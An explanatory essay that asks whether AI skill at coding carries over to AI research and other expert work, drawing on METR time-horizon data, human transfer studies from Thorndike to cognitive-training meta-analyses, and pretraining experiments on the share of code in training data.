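# Would automating software engineering carry over to AI research and other expert work?

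## What would it mean for coding ability to transfer?

Transfer happens when training on one task changes performance on another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and machine-learning researchers use the word in much the same sense. Transfer has become a pressing question for AI because current systems are so uneven. They are strongest at software, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. They do worse on work that requires judgement and has no set of correct answers to check against, which includes much of what scientists, doctors and lawyers do.

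Many people expect the rest of expert work to follow software before long. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting one chart of progress on software tasks, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Similarly, several forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace, begin with the full automation of coding. In both cases, a conclusion that goes beyond software is drawn from evidence about software, which requires an argument that coding ability transfers or that some other process would have the same effect.

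### How good AI is at software in late 2026

The chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the same tasks to human professionals and to AI agents, meaning models that can run commands and use tools over many steps. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent METR then fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve predicts success half the time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* the human time, the curve has roughly this form:

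$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% reliability is shorter than *h*, and is a quarter of *h* when β is 1. The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

When the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made her predictions for 2026 in January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about twelve. Cotra (2026) recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median guess for the end of the year had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of anything above 40. On November 20, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which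 uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (around forty hours), and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts progress near the top of Cotra's range, though the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

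The forty-hour estimate is uncertain. METR had warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set of tasks, and Cotra's twelve-hour figure had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set includes longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ. An error that size would put a forty-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

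The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rapid growth is better established than any single point on the chart.

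A bigger worry is that few jobs resemble METR's older tasks, which are self-contained and well specified, and which a program can score. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

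Similarly, OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on the tasks its employees actually assign than on METR's original, more checkable ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam, an author and investor, tried to estimate the gap. By Faisal's account of the calculation, the time horizon on real work at 80% reliability is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with benchmark-based estimates 33 and 41 times as long. These multiples are rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark estimates from a general index of AI capability instead of running the models as METR would have. He also addresses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

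But the direction matches other evidence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it sets for employees. Two of the six rank at the top of Epoch's capability index.

Even within software, skill at tidy tasks carries over only partly to untidy ones, so it would be rash to assume that it carries over fully to law.

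### What counts as transfer

Under this definition, learning to code must cause the change in the other skill. A model that is good at both coding and law has not shown transfer, because it may have learned law from legal texts. To measure transfer, a researcher could take two copies of one model, give one extra coding practice, and test both on legal questions. The difference between their scores is the transfer, and it is negative if the extra practice made the model worse at law.

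Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained one. A model that practises fixing bugs in Python and then gets better at fixing them in JavaScript shows near transfer. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with the trained one. If the same practice made the model better at working out why a patient has a fever, that would be far transfer. There is no sharp line between the two, and AI research includes tasks of both kinds. Writing the code for an experiment is close to ordinary programming, while deciding whether the experiment is worth running has little in common with it.

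The kind of training also matters, because language models learn to code in at least two stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and code. For example, if a programmer has started a list of the days of the week with "Monday", the model learns to predict "Tuesday". It isn't trained to solve problems at this stage, so any skill it gains comes from getting better at prediction.

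Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes later. The model attempts tasks and earns a reward when an automatic check passes. A typical task is to fix a broken program that comes with a set of tests. The model tries one repair after another, the computer runs the tests, and training strengthens whatever the model did on the attempts that passed. This works well for code and much of mathematics because a machine can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the method is less suited to work like choosing a new research direction, where it is unclear what would count as success or takes a long time to find out. A finding about one stage may not hold for the other, because a model may learn different things from reading a lot of code than from practising on failing tests.

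### The parts of an AI research project

Programming is one part of AI research. A project might, for example, study attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. In the standard version, the model compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

The team first has to choose a question. It might decide to spend six months on reducing the computation needed for long documents before turning to other problems. Then it needs an idea, say sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the others. Next it designs an experiment, choosing which model to modify, how much retraining to allow and what to compare the result with. It writes and debugs the code that replaces the old attention with the new. Then it runs the experiment, which means reserving chips, launching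 the job and watching for crashes. If the altered model is faster but does slightly worse on long documents, the team has to work out why. The idea may be bad, the retraining may have been too short, or there may be a bug nobody noticed. Last, the team decides whether to drop the idea, adjust it or try it on a bigger model.

In practice, people don't follow these steps strictly in order. When they get a strange result at the end, they go back to guessing at causes and designing small experiments to test their guesses, which forms a smaller loop within the larger one.

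For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers and engineers how they spent their days and what AI might take over. The sample is small and the answers are now dated, but they describe the work in unusual detail. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter enormously to a project, though these seemed to take little dedicated time. One of the six pointed out that a poor choice of topic at the start undermines all the work that follows.

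Owen sorted the work by how easy it looked to automate. Writing a first version of the code, debugging and monitoring training runs looked easier. High-level planning and analyzing results looked harder, since both call for deep reasoning in new situations. The researchers disagreed about how formulaic detailed planning is, and so about how easy it would be to automate. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, but they differed a lot on how far it would go. Two foresaw agents that would turn a plain-language description into a finished experiment, while one called a 20 to 50 percent gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound.

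Owen also showed them two tests that AI systems could not yet pass. One was to add sparse attention to an existing codebase, retrain the model and measure its performance. The other was to find a timing error in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight predicted that an AI able to solve tests like these could automate a significant amount of AI research and development. From some participants' accounts of their work, Owen inferred that such an AI might take over half of a researcher's hours.

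That is a great deal, but the sparse-attention test begins after someone has chosen the question and had the idea. If implementation takes half the hours on a project and AI makes that half instant, with everything else unchanged, the project goes twice as fast. Any further speedup requires faster work at the other stages.

One participant warned that hours are a poor guide in either direction. Someone who can test ten ideas in the time it used to take to test one has less need to guess right the first time. But three participants thought a shortage of computing power might hold automation back even once AI was capable enough. Another doubted that researchers could hand over the coding without losing something. This person said that for new work, "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing the research.

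Two years later, implementation has indeed been automated first, and faster than most of the eight expected. The *Technical primer* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how AI companies were using agents as of November 2026. The agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This relies on research taste, the skill of choosing questions, ideas and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort.

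### Four routes from coding to other work

Suppose a patient who takes five drugs develops a tremor, and a doctor has to work out why. There are four ways progress at coding could lead to an AI that handles this problem better.

The simplest kind is direct transfer, where training on coding itself makes the model better at something else. Practice at tracing a fault through a large program might teach a model to rule out causes one at a time, and that habit might help it diagnose a patient, even without any added medical training.

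In the tool route, the model does other work by writing and running software. For example, it could write a program that searches thousands of patient records for the same combination of drugs and counts how often a tremor followed. The model's medical knowledge may not have improved, but it has turned part of the medical question into a computing question, which it is good at.

On the method route, developers take the kind of training that worked for coding and apply it to another field. In medicine, for example, they might collect thousands of old cases with confirmed diagnoses, let the model attempt them, and reward it for each correct answer. Only the training method carries over, not any skill the model learned from coding. Mathematics is the clearest real example, since reinforcement learning has driven gains there as well as in code.

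The least direct route is acceleration, in which automated coding speeds up AI research and the research produces more broadly capable models. For example, agents that write and run experiments might help a company find a better way to pretrain models, and the next model might be better at medicine and many other things. AISI describes the underlying loop, in which AI helps with the research behind its successors, and those successors, being better, can help even more.

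These are easy to confuse because they often predict the same thing. If a new model beats its predecessor at both coding and medicine, any of the four could be responsible, or the new model may just be larger and trained on more medical text. METR has found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though at very different absolute levels. This supports the view that other work will follow software, but it doesn't show what caused the progress.

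Each of these possibilities needs a different test. The comparison between two copies of one model tests for direct transfer, provided neither copy can run code during the medical test. To test the tool route, the researcher gives the model the ability to run code and then takes it away; if the medical score falls, part of the score depended on the software. Training a model on medical cases and measuring how far it improves gives evidence on the method route. Testing the acceleration route requires a record of how fast AI improved before and after agents took over the coding, because a single model can't show whether progress sped up. The researcher must also account for other changes over that period, such as in the supply of chips.

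Developers have used reinforcement learning on mathematics as well as code, so the gains in mathematics may not come from coding skill. The method evidently works in a second field with checkable answers, but these gains don't show what training on code alone would have done, or how the method would do in a field where nobody can write a check for the answers. Direct transfer would need no extra work in each new field, while reusing the method would require somebody to gather cases and build a reliable check each time.

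Negative results don't generalize any better. An experiment might show that coding practice does nothing for medical diagnosis, but that wouldn't count against the acceleration route, which requires coding to help with AI research, not with medicine. Conversely, coding practice might make a model slightly better at everything without speeding up AI research much, if the slow steps turn out to be choosing the research question and waiting for chips.

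## How far do trained skills transfer in people?

Psychologists began collecting evidence on transfer in people to test an old belief, held by many teachers, that working hard at Latin and geometry exercised the whole mind and helped pupils think better about everything. In the 1980s people began to make similar claims about computer programming. The idea that an AI with superhuman coding skill would also make a good scientist or doctor resembles both beliefs.

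### Shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether improvement carries over between tasks, using tasks simple enough to score. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved with practice, but less so on other shapes. Even neighbouring sizes didn't always improve together. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, one such gap could be luck, but the gaps appeared much more often than luck would produce.

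In another experiment, five people practised marking every word on printed pages that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after, they took related tests, such as marking words with *i* and *t* or finding misspellings. To show how much a second attempt helps by itself, eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. They got 5 to 14 percent faster but missed more words. The trained group carried over only part of its improvement to the related tests. Its accuracy rose most on words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, pairs that each share a letter with the practised one.

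The most lopsided result came from someone who spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. This person's time fell by 30 percent on verbs but only 3 percent on other parts of speech, and errors on those rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two have elements in common. These elements can be as narrow as looking out for the letter *s* or fairly general. One of the people who practiced guessing areas did improve on other shapes, apparently by forming a habit of correcting for a known error, such as a tendency to guess too low, which works on triangles as well as rectangles. Thorndike later gave an example from school, where addition improves multiplication because multiplication is largely addition.

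These experiments were rough, as the two psychologists admitted, with a handful of people and noisy scores. The theory is also somewhat hard to test after the fact, because once a skill has transferred, one can nearly always find some element that the two tasks share. It is more useful for predicting transfer in advance. Skill in software engineering should carry over to the code-writing part of AI research, but it's much harder to list what software engineering shares with medicine beyond a few habits of diagnosis.

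### How far apart are two jobs?

"Near" and "far" are crude labels, and researchers have often used them to mean different things. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this for a century of confused argument and proposed nine dimensions instead. Three describe what a person carries over, and six describe how the new situation differs from the old one. Here is roughly where two career changes would fall on these dimensions.

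| Dimension | Software engineer to AI researcher | Software engineer to physician |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill (exact procedure or loose principle) | Both: debugging carries over as it is, experimental design only as principles | Loose principles only |
| Performance change (speed, accuracy or approach) | Faster, more accurate coding; perhaps a better approach to experiments | At best, a better approach to diagnosis |
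| Memory demands (whether the person must notice that the skill applies) | Low for coding, higher for interpreting results | High: nothing about a fever brings a debugger to mind |
| Knowledge domain | Neighbouring | Distant |
| Physical context | Same desk and computer | Clinic or hospital |
| Time since learning | Little or none | Years of medical training in between |
| Purpose of the activity | From building a product to finding something out | From building a product to treating a person |
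| Social context | Similar teams | Patients, families, nurses |
| Modality | Code and text in both | Speech, touch, scans |

For an engineer who becomes a researcher, the change is small on most rows of the table but large on the row for purpose. Someone who has always worked from a specification now has to take on the earlier stages of a project and decide what is worth finding out. For an engineer who moves to medicine, the change is large on every row.

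Some of these distances are smaller for a language model. It doesn't have to get used to a new building, and unlike an engineer, it has usually read a great deal of medicine. But the purpose and the kind of skill involved differ as much for a model as for a person.

Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because people transfer skills under some conditions and many of the conditions that matter most remain untested.

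### What happens when people train their minds

Other psychologists have estimated that effect size anyway. Their best data come from studies of cognitive training, which is mentally demanding exercise meant to improve thinking in general. Most of these studies focus on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work with it. People with more working memory tend to reason better and do better at school, so exercises that increased it ought to have broad benefits.

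Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, carried out a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier meta-analyses. It draws on 1,555 measured effects. For each one, the effect size compares the improvement of the trained group with that of a control group. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the formula is:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})}{SD}$$

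*T* and *C* are the average scores of the trained and control groups, and *SD* is the standard deviation of scores before the training. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an effect size of 0.30 would be 4.5 points.

The first of three statistical models covers near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tasks, in 99 samples of people. The second covers far transfer, from the same training to skills such as reasoning and language, in 119 samples. The third adds video games, music lessons, chess lessons and exergames, which combine mental and physical exercise, for a total of 233 samples.

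| | All studies | Active control groups only | Corrected for publication bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, memory training | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, memory training | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Far transfer, all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

How much far transfer a study finds depends mostly on whether it uses an active control group. Suppose one class of children spends six weeks on memory games while another carries on as usual. The first class gets novelty, attention from researchers and perhaps a sense that it should do better, any of which might raise its scores on a reasoning test. An active control group spends the six weeks on another demanding activity, so it gets most of those things too. Among children without learning disabilities, the effect size of memory training for far transfer was 0.13 across all studies and 0.01 against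 active controls.

Publication bias also inflates the reported effects. The typical study had about 20 people per group, but Sala and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 175 per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. Small studies therefore reach statistical significance mainly when luck exaggerates the effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results.

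The exact zero in the bottom corner is partly a result of the method. Where the main test for publication bias found no clear sign of a real effect, the researchers generally chose the estimate closest to zero, a rule that almost always gives a result near zero. But the uncorrected figures against active controls are also tiny. When Sala and colleagues directly pooled all the far-transfer samples with active controls, they got an effect of 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.07. The top of that range is about one point on an IQ test.

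Near transfer held up much better, but it may not show that the exercises enlarged working memory. Working memory and reasoning are closely correlated, so a larger working memory should have improved reasoning too. Reasoning didn't improve, and Sala and colleagues think people had mostly become better at a certain type of memory test. A similar worry applies to AI models that improve on benchmarks resembling their training tasks.

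Barnett and Ceci would object that the average mixes very different things. In *Cognitive training*, a later defence of the null result, Gobet and Sala reply that if some programmes worked and others didn't, the results would vary by more than chance alone would produce, and for far transfer they don't. To show how easily chance misleads, they retell a textbook exercise in which a computer drew the correlations for 30 invented studies at random from a population where the true correlation was 0.33. The correlations ran from –0.10 to 0.56, and readers can find several plausible but false patterns in them, such as a stronger link in large organizations.

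This reply is good but limited. It shows that ten versions of one kind of intervention, mostly short courses meant to improve thinking, all do about equally little for other abilities. It can't show what ten years of professional programming would do for someone who moves into research. Sala and colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, their result covers only the programmes and populations they examined, but they still call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition" and point out that even years of schooling seem to raise general ability only modestly.

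### Is music an exception?

The most specific challenge to the null result concerns music lessons. Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis of 54 studies of children found an effect of 0.18 overall and only 0.06 against active controls. Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalyzed that meta-analysis in *Near and far transfer*.

Bigand and Tillmann noticed that some control groups had an unfair advantage. In several studies, the control children practised phonological skills, such as picking out the sounds within words, and were then tested on those skills. The test measured near transfer for them but far transfer for the children who took music lessons. An effect of zero in such a study would be a fairly impressive result for music lessons, because it would mean they had helped phonological skills as much as phonology lessons had.

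The reanalysis removed 21 of these lopsided comparisons, then the studies that had not tested the children beforehand, then seven outliers. The remaining effect was 0.23 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.33), or three or four IQ points.

But this figure combines active and passive control groups. The difference between them was no longer statistically significant after the exclusions, but that doesn't show there is no difference. Bigand and Tillmann make a stronger case that the 2019 analysis should be re-examined, because its music data have the same flaw. Music supplied 36 of the analysis's 233 far-transfer samples, so it might turn out to be an exception without changing the conclusions about memory training or video games.

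The episode also shows that a control group can be too active, and the same could happen in an experiment on language models. If a researcher gives one model extra coding practice and another extra medical practice, then tests both on medicine, the coding model will probably score lower. That result would be weak evidence about whether the coding practice helped.

### Chess masters and a hidden analogy

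Chess shows why expert skill might not transfer to other tasks. In experiments published in 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could replace most of the pieces from a real game, while a beginner could replace only a few. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage nearly vanished. The advantage came from familiar groups of pieces learned over years of play, which Chase and Simon called chunks, rather than from a better memory in general. A random position contains hardly any chunks.

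If much of expertise consists of chunks like these, little of it will be useful in another field. Sala and colleagues cite studies in which experts did markedly worse when they moved to another branch of their own subject. Some people do excel in several fields, but they attribute this to high general ability, which helps a person learn anything. Their analysis has only three samples with active controls, too few to settle whether chess lessons make children cleverer. The average effect in those three was 0.05.

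A good engineer presumably has chunks too, such as the typical pattern of a race condition (a bug that depends on which of two processes finishes first). These would help with the code in an AI experiment but not with reading an X-ray.

People sometimes have the knowledge they need and still don't use it. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this in 1980 with a puzzle about a patient who has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

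Only about one person in ten thinks of the solution to the radiation problem unaided. Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. The same idea solves the radiation problem, but only around three in ten of those who had just read the story solved it. Once the experimenters hinted that the story might help, roughly three quarters did.

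So most of them could use the analogy but failed to notice it. Similarly, according to *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, students often know a concept from an earlier course but don't realize that it applies to a new problem. Barnett and Ceci's "memory demands" concern this kind of noticing. It may be the easiest of the nine to fix in an AI system, since a user can supply the hint in one sentence. In research, though, usually nobody knows in advance which old idea will help.

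### Learning to program

Programming is the obvious human case to check, and in the 1980s people argued over whether learning it improves thinking in general. The debate centred on Logo, a programming language in which children can write commands that make a "turtle" draw a spiral. Seymour Papert, its best-known advocate, argued that children who teach a computer how to think begin to explore their own thinking. Others predicted that programmers would become more rigorous in general, better at breaking problems into parts, and more willing to track down and fix their mistakes. Pea and Kurland (1984) noted that several million American children were already learning to program, and that schools below high-school level taught it mainly for these supposed effects on thinking.

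Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, tested whether learning to program improves children's planning. This seemed plausible because planning is a large part of programming (a rule of thumb they quote gives it a third of the time on a software project), and a programmer finds out quickly when a plan is bad. They followed two programming classes at a private school in Manhattan for a year, one of 8- and 9-year-olds and one of 11- and 12-year-olds, and compared them with children in the same grades who didn't program. When asked to plan a schedule of classroom chores, the programmers didn't produce better plans or arrive at them in a better way.

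A year later the researchers tried again with a version much closer to programming, in which the children commanded a robot on a computer to do the chores. The programmers still had no advantage.

With a few dozen children of each age, these studies could easily have missed a modest effect. More basically, the children may not have learned much that could transfer. Following Papert, many teachers let children discover Logo with little direct instruction. Pea and Kurland distinguished the claim that programming *can* discipline thinking from the claim that it *will*. They found the first quite plausible if teachers taught the thinking skills explicitly, but nobody had run that experiment at the time. Daily Papert's *Debate Grows on LOGO's Effect on Thinking Skills* reports that Pea later advised schools to teach children explicitly how to apply the principles of programming elsewhere.

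David Klahr and Sharon Carver ran such an experiment. Their team first found that children in two ordinary Logo courses had not learned to debug effectively by discovery. So they worked out the steps of good debugging and taught them directly: comparing what the program did with what was intended, describing the difference, thinking about what kind of bug could cause it, and using the program's structure to narrow down where the bug is. Children who learned to debug this way also got better at finding mistakes in written instructions that had nothing to do with computers.

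Later research mostly agreed. In their 1992 review, *Kognitive Effekte computergestützten Lernens*, De Corte, Verschaffel and Schrooten reported that newer Logo studies had tended to find positive effects on thinking skills and their transfer, after disappointing early results. In a 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on learning to program, Ronny Scherer and colleagues found positive effects on tests of both near and far transfer, with larger effects on near transfer. These averages need the same scrutiny as the memory-training results. A programming course is new and exciting, so if the comparison group has only its usual lessons, that excitement may explain some of the apparent transfer.

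The safer reading of this evidence is that children transferred debugging when somebody had taught it to them as a general method, not that programming by itself makes people better thinkers. Reinforcement learning on code looks more like the discovery approach, since a model can earn a reward for passing tests without working out a method that would also apply to correcting written directions or diagnosing a patient. The model may still work out such a method, and it gets far more practice than the children in Manhattan did.

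### Scientists outside their own field

The closest human evidence on research skill comes from a 1999 study by Christian Schunn and John Anderson. They asked psychologists who studied memory, psychologists who worked on other subjects, and undergraduates to design experiments that could decide between two explanations of why people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. A computer program supplied simulated results.

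Both groups of psychologists had skills that many of the undergraduates lacked. They designed experiments with the competing theories in mind, kept the designs simple enough to interpret, and went back to the theories once they had results. These skills evidently didn't depend on knowing about memory, but that knowledge did help in choosing experimental conditions. The memory researchers had a better idea of, for example, how long to wait before testing someone's recall.

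So there seems to be a general skill of doing experiments, at least within psychology. The outsiders were still psychologists, so they were working much closer to their own field than a software engineer would be in medicine. Schunn and Anderson also compared existing groups and didn't train anyone, so part of the gap between professors and undergraduates may come from who becomes a professor rather than from training.

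A software engineer probably has some of the general part already, since changing one line at a time to find a bug is a controlled experiment. The specific part looks more like research taste, because it involves knowing which of many reasonable experiments will be informative. In this study, that required knowledge of the field.

### Transfer as faster learning

Nearly all of these studies test people once, soon after training, without first letting them learn anything new. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that such tests miss much of the benefit of earlier learning. An engineer on her first day at medical school would fail a diagnosis exam, as would her classmates. A more useful test would measure whether she learns medicine faster than they do.

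In one example, fifth-graders and college students had to draw up a plan to save the bald eagle. Both groups produced poor plans, so an ordinary test would have shown no effect from the college students' extra years of education. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the college students asked much better questions, for instance about the eagles' relationship to their habitat, which put them in a better position to learn.

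Schwartz and Bransford had also shown the effect in an experiment. One group of students analyzed data from psychology experiments and then heard a lecture explaining them. A second group summarized a text on the same subject and heard the same lecture, and a third analyzed the data but heard no lecture. When the students later had to predict the results of a new experiment, the first group did much better than the other two. Analyzing the data alone had taught students little that showed up on a test, but it had prepared them to learn from the lecture.

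This helps explain why researchers disagree so much about transfer. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) report in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* that some say it is very hard to find and others say it is everywhere if you know where to look. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out in 1901 that training might leave someone no better at a second task but able to improve at it faster, and that their own experiments measured only ability. The effect sizes that Sala and colleagues pooled also come from tests taken immediately after training, so they can't rule out faster improvement either.

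Faster learning could become an excuse for any null result, since a benefit that hasn't appeared yet might always appear later. Researchers can test for it by giving both groups the same new lesson and measuring how much each group learns. With language models, this would add one step to the two-copy comparison. After the extra coding practice, the researcher would train both copies on the same few hundred medical cases. If the two started level and the coding copy reached a given score after fewer cases, coding would have transferred in a way that a single medical exam would miss. That transfer would also make the method route cheaper, because developers would need to collect fewer cases for each new field.

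## Does code in the training text make a language model better at other things?

Researchers have run the two-copy comparison on pretraining many times, partly because every AI company has to decide how much code to include. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for its successor, Llama 3 (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, *To Code, or Not to Code?*, 2025). The models in these experiments are far smaller than today's best, but the evidence on direct transfer is unusually clean because the researchers choose all the training text.

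### Isolating the effect of code

The idea that code makes models better at reasoning in general began with looser comparisons. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) traces it partly to speculation about why some versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 reasoned better than earlier ones. The better versions had seen more code, but they may have differed in other ways too. Comparing Llama 2 with Code Llama is only a little better. Code Llama is Llama 2 with further training on code, so a gain might come from the additional training rather than from the code itself.

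In a controlled experiment, researchers train several models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of computation, vary only the share of code, and test the models on tasks that involve no code. But if the total amount of data stays the same, adding code means removing ordinary text, so a model whose training data is half code gets half as much text about history and medicine as one trained without code. A low score on history might mean that code does harm, or only that the missing text was useful.

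Petty and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in two ways. In the "competitive" version, every model read 132 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which between 0 and 90% were code. In the "additive" version, every model read the same 132 billion tokens of English, with code added on top. If *m* is the share of code, the total is:

$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{English}}}{1-m}$$

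At 50% code, the model reads 264 billion tokens, which also doubles the amount of training. The researchers therefore trained additional models on the same total numbers of tokens, using only English text.

### Gains on formal tasks, losses on knowledge

These models were small, with 374 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers trained five copies of each from different random starting points. More code helped most where the answer looks a bit like code. In one task, the model had to turn sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into logical formulas. Some of the sentences used familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions. On these harder sentences, the trend line implies a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive version, and slightly more in the additive one. Code also helped with arithmetic on large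 numbers, although in the competitive version the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code.

The same models got worse at rewriting English sentences in the passive voice, at working out what a speaker is hinting at, and at general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has. These losses also appeared in the additive version, where the models were trained on just as much English, so having less English text can't fully explain them.

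Petty and colleagues also tested the models on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about code. On the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive version, they found no statistically significant change in the average effect. But the effects varied more from task to task than chance would produce, and the top quarter of them were larger than chance would produce. Code seems to have changed what the models were good at more than it made them better overall.

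Aryabumi and colleagues trained 64 models, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, and reached a more positive conclusion. Their main result is a relative gain of 8.2% in reasoning about ordinary text, so a score of 50 would rise to about 54. The gain depends on the order of training. They trained the model first on equal parts code and text, then on mostly text with about 10% code.

Mixing code in throughout training helped less than the two-stage recipe. The best mixture was a quarter code, which raised reasoning scores by 3.4% over no code, while training only on code lowered them by 18.3%. World knowledge fell by 3.4% at a quarter code and by 31% at three quarters. The two-stage recipe avoided this loss and scored about 4% above the text-only model on knowledge. A developer can therefore get some benefit from code without losing world knowledge, provided the model is trained on plenty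 of text afterwards.

### Programs, or the writing around them?

"Code" in these experiments can include a lot of English. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a fifth of the programs in all-code training data with markup such as HTML and Markdown, which is often ordinary writing with formatting added. Reasoning improved by 2.8%, but coding got 15.7% worse. Swapping in programmers' online discussions and notebooks raised reasoning by 6.3% and also hurt coding. If training on programs were the main cause of better reasoning, replacing some of them should have made reasoning worse. But almost any English might help a model trained only on code.

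Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They separated standalone programs, with the comments stripped out, from documents that mix code and explanation, such as a worked problem in finance. They trained every model on the mixed documents. They removed only the standalone programs, and replaced them with more of all the other text.

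As expected, the models trained on programs were much better at programming. But on mathematics, the main model scored 14.4% lower on average than its counterpart trained without programs. It did about as well as the counterpart on simple word problems but 22.6% worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that programs alone don't improve reasoning in general, and that the gains attributed to them in earlier studies probably came from the mixed documents.

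This is the most important revision of the 2024 results, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The researchers repeated the experiment on four other models. Two are dense, which means they use all their parameters on every token, and two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks ("experts"). Each cell gives the score with programs, then the score without them.

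| Model | Mathematics average | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 36.2 / 38.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 31.6 / 32.9 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 45.1 / 46.6 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 20.1 / 25.1 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

In three of the four models, the average gap is only 3 to 6 percent. All four did worse with programs on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. But they all did better with programs on OlympiadBench, where the main model did 47% worse.

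The models trained without code were also trained on more mathematics, because mathematical text replaced some of the code. The result therefore shows that a page of code is less useful for mathematics than an average page of the other material. It doesn't show that code harms mathematical ability. Testing that would require an experiment that adds code without removing other text.

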